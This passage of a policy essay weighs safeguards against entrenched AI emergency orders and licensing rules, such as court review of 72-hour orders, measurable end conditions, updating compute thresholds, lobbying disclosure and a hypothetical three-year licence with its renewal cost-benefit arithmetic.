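The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no such check. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stricter procedure. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court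 considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar limit without a court. Each frontier laboratory would have an independent team inside it with the power to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. All the laboratories would pay into a fund run by an independent body, so that none paid its own supervisors directly. The team could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it. Laboratories would have a fast right of appeal, and the supervisors would have to record their decisions not to act.

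The proposal is still a sketch: it does not specify how long the short stop would last, and the independent body does not exist. The laboratories would join by contract, so one that faced an expensive stop could withdraw, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law will eventually be necessary. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could gain if laboratories had to adopt it. Legislators may be reluctant to pass such a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that none of the newer frontier AI bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York would require developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

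A separate decision-maker can also come to agree out of habit. Israel has been under a state of emergency since its creation in 1948, although its parliament, the Knesset, must renew it every year. According to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*, renewal has become routine. Courts can have the same problem if they hear only from the government, as the secret court that allowed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records did.

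A final limit that nobody can extend would avoid all this. Poland's constitution, for example, allows a state of emergency for 90 days and a single extension of 60. But if the danger is still there on day 151, officials will be tempted to ignore the law, which is why Ackerman preferred to require a larger majority for each extension.

### What the renewal depends on

Some controls outlast their danger because nobody has said what would show that the danger had passed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary written while the June order was in force, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved.

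Setting a measurable end condition in advance would help. The June order could have ended automatically once government testers confirmed that the technique Amazon had found failed in, say, 99% of attempts. Anthropic's new filter met that standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers record what will count as success before they see the results.

End conditions fail when they depend on something other than the danger that prompted the control, such as the peace treaty in the telephone case or the formal declaration in Britain's wartime export law. Who supplies the measurements also matters, since computer makers' own forecasts helped to raise the export thresholds.

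Fixed thresholds cause a slower kind of entrenchment because they cover more products every year without a vote to expand the control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier will be 64 times below the frontier in three years. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. A threshold ten times higher would still cover 81 models.

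The EU can change its threshold but has no formula for doing so. California's frontier AI law requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. If the legislature ignores its advice, the old thresholds stay. The department is taking public comments on three of the definitions through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on an earlier state report, recommends fixed review dates, set procedures and an updater with enough money and expertise.

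It may be a mistake to use computing power as the trigger for a licence at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count, for example, the computing power a developer uses to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, which they think would mean five to ten American firms. That trigger should stay suitable for longer, but it would also cover the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise easily.

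Automatic updates have the opposite fault. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a model can drop out of the rules when newer models overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous. ARI wants regular reviews of its thresholds but would never let the level of safety fall below one already set. This ratchet is deliberate and is meant to stop developers from weakening their own commitments. But if the regulator set a requirement too high by mistake, correcting it would be difficult before the whole law expired after nine years.

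Publishing evidence before each renewal is meant to prevent renewals that change only the expiry date. ARI's plan would stagger reviews of each part of the law over its later years, followed by a GAO review. Frazier suggests that university law centres could judge AI laws against criteria the legislature set beforehand. He also recommends "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the agency shows it can enforce the law. This would reduce the risk that legislators have to judge a programme that has barely started.

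Secrecy is the usual obstacle to these safeguards. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the administration's unpublished August framework as voluntary in name only. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which officials may classify a decision's contents but never its existence. Public evidence can also go unread. The committee reports on the copyright stopgaps were public, yet Congress passed nine stopgaps.

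Lobbying disclosure could go further than current US reports. A renewal rule could require anyone who lobbies for or against an extension to publish, within a week, what they asked for and whom they asked. Researchers could then see whether firms had lobbied before officials decided. Companies could still work through trade associations, or have their chief executives raise the matter in a conversation about something else. Disclosure also misses influence through careers, which is why ARI would restrict moves between examiners and the developers they examine.

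### Leaving less to defend

Firms lobby hardest for controls that protect them, so a licence should be worth as little as possible to the firm that holds it. The government could issue one to every applicant that passes the same test, with no limit on how many it issues and no exemption from the test for existing holders. If firms could not sell their licences, Tullock's trap could not arise, because no firm would have bought one.

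ARI's blueprint removes some less obvious advantages of compliance. Following the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits, and it would satisfy a state's rule only if the federal one was at least as strict. Developers would therefore lose little when the law expired, but they would also have little reason to help pass it. Drafting cannot remove the fixed costs, which Rosenbacke and colleagues admit large laboratories can absorb most easily. They suggest shared supervisory services for smaller laboratories.

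A lighter rule would create fewer defenders. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government before selling them. They would confidentially report each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. This power needs the same limits as any other emergency order. Otherwise officials could use it to do what the June letter to Anthropic did, but much more efficiently.

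The last safeguard is a plan for closing the control down. Without one, a control can formally end but still have lasting effects, as the June order did through Anthropic's promises. The law firm Spencer Fane says the exact terms of those promises are still secret. It also advises companies to cover sudden government shutdowns in their AI contracts and to make sure they can switch to another model. Those clauses will outlast the order too, but they seem harmless and probably useful.

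Closing everything can also be a mistake, as chemical companies found when they lost the watchlist checks, so an exit plan has to list what should survive. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that their independent body dissolve if nobody uses it. That test is reasonable for a voluntary body, but it would never close one that laboratories were legally required to use.

### Using general law instead

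Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would avoid the problem by not writing technology-specific rules. He argues that negligence, contract, fraud and criminal law can already deal with AI, as they dealt with earlier inventions. In his account, new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, which organised incumbents shape. Lawmakers also have to guess how a technology will develop. When they guess wrong, changing a rule takes so long that agencies turn to guidance and informal pressure, which the public can hardly see. The unpublished framework of August 2026 fits this description rather well.

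A court judgment appeals to people worried about entrenchment because it creates no licence holders or licensing staff, and nobody has to renew it. Frazier thinks applying old laws to new technology slows progress. His example is a rule requiring drivers to set out warning triangles when a truck stops at the roadside, which makes little sense for a driverless truck. But that is a narrow rule about one technology, so Dickinson could fairly cite it to support his own view.

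The weakness of general law is that it mostly acts after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit deters less when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns, and even Anthropic, at its May valuation, could not have paid for a trillion-dollar disaster. Victims would also need evidence that only the developer has. And industries seek exemptions from general law, such as the nuclear liability cap, just as they seek controls.

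General law therefore seems well suited to common harms that a developer could pay for, but much less suited to rare, enormous ones. A licence could address only the enormous ones, and developers could remain liable for everything else.

### A three-year licence

The June 2026 executive order forbids mandatory licensing of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so Congress would have to pass a law to create a licence. Suppose it did so with the following rules, in which all the numbers are invented.

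| Part of the law | Rule |
|---|---|
| Term | January 2028 to December 2030 |
| Who needs a licence | Any developer releasing a model that scores above 60 out of 100 on a test of how much it helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Each application | A licensing office answers within 30 days or the developer may release the model. The office can ask a court for 30 more days |
| Threshold | The office tests the best freely downloadable model every January and July. If it scores above the threshold, the threshold rises to that score |
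| Evidence | GAO publishes a review by March 2030, and anyone who lobbies on renewal discloses it within a week |
| Renewal | Each house votes separately on the licence by October 2030, and no single member can block the vote |
| Majority needed | More than half in 2030, and 60% from 2033 |
| Exit | Licences end with the law, and firms cannot sell them. Staff contracts end 90 days later, except that ten testers move to CAISI. The office deletes developers' confidential files within six months, apart from incident reports |

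Congress decides on renewal and GAO writes the review because the licensing office has an interest in the outcome. The first vote, in 2030, needs only a simple majority, rather than the 60 votes most Senate bills need, because the danger might well be growing and Congress would have little more than two years of evidence. Developers would have adapted by 2033, so the threshold then rises to 60%. It goes no higher because a 70% rule would let 31 senators end the licence while most of Congress still thought it necessary.

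The threshold follows freely downloadable models because a licence cannot keep an ability from anyone who can already download it. Suppose the best such model scores 45 in January 2028 and gains five points every six months. The threshold stays at 60 until January 2030, when it rises to 65, and it reaches 70 that July. A new model scoring 68 would need a licence in 2029 but not in August 2030. However, a careless foreign developer could loosen the American rule by publishing a dangerous model. A popular commercial product might also give the same ability to far more people than a download would.

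### Which mistake costs more

Congress could err in 2030 by renewing the licence after the danger has passed or by letting it lapse while the danger is growing.

Suppose 20 releases a year need a licence, and each 30-day delay costs developers and users $50 million. With another $200 million a year for paperwork and staff, the licence costs $1.2 billion a year, or $3.6 billion over a three-year term. A mistaken first renewal costs much more than that if later renewals become routine. If each later renewal has a 50% chance, the licence lasts six more years on average and costs another $7.2 billion. If the chance is 90%, it lasts 30 more years on average and costs another $36 billion.

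Now suppose the danger is growing, and a lapse raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 percentage point in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. Suppose also that Congress restores the licence after three years, which is optimistic, since the chemical plant rules had been gone for longer than that by September 2026. The expected damage is $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion, or $7 billion in all. The lapse saves the $3.6 billion that the licence would have cost, so the second mistake has a net cost of $3.4 billion.

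Congress should renew if the danger is likely enough to be growing. The table shows how likely that has to be.

| Cost of the disaster | Licence ends after one more term | 50% chance of each later renewal | 90% chance of each later renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Never worth renewing | Never worth renewing | Never worth renewing |
| $100 billion | 51% | 68% | 91% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 10% | 35% |

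The answer depends on the size of the disaster multiplied by how much the licence reduces its probability. If the licence prevented only a tenth as many disasters as assumed, the bottom row would become the middle one. Current American bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at around $1 billion of damage, according to CSIS. Disasters of that size could not justify a licence this expensive. The COVID-19 pandemic, by comparison, cost trillions. Two members of Congress could agree about how fast AI was improving and still vote differently because one was thinking of a power cut and the other of a pandemic.

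The 5% in the bottom row also depends on the cost of delay, and would become 44% if a month's delay cost $500 million per release instead of $50 million. But GAO could estimate that cost from two years of sales, whereas nobody can observe the disasters that a licence prevented. Congress could also reduce the cost of delay by shortening the review.

GAO could still count the serious flaws that the office found and the developer's own tests had missed, and the releases that changed as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of changed decisions is more informative than the number of stops. But if the office found nothing in its first 40 reviews, the true rate of serious flaws could plausibly be as high as 7%. A clean record might also mean that developers were testing more carefully because they expected a review.

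The columns show how much the other safeguards matter. For a trillion-dollar disaster, if later renewals were nearly automatic, Congress would have to think it 35% likely that the danger was growing to justify renewing the control. If each later renewal had an even chance of passing, 10% would be enough. It makes sense to renew a control on weaker evidence when it is easier to end.

### Emergency orders against a single model

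Most of these safeguards are too slow for an order like the one in June. Six days after it took effect, four House members were still asking for the evidence, so Congress could hardly have voted on an extension in time. A schedule for updating thresholds is unnecessary if the order names particular models, because newer models will soon replace them.

A fast order needs an outside decision within days, a measurable end condition and an end date for any promises the company makes. Under ARI's rule, the Commerce Department would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June to go to court. The judge would have seen Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same thing, and probably the open letter from the cybersecurity experts. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so the order might have survived, but the department would have had to give its reasons.

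A standing licence needs the slower safeguards because it lasts long enough for firms to adapt and for thresholds to go out of date. It would probably also need an emergency power for dangers that appear after a model is released. If the licence lapsed and the emergency power did not, officials could recreate the licence through successive 72-hour orders, much as presidents used emergency powers to continue export controls without a statute. The emergency power should expire on the same day as the licence, and until then officials should need a court's permission to issue a second order on the same facts.
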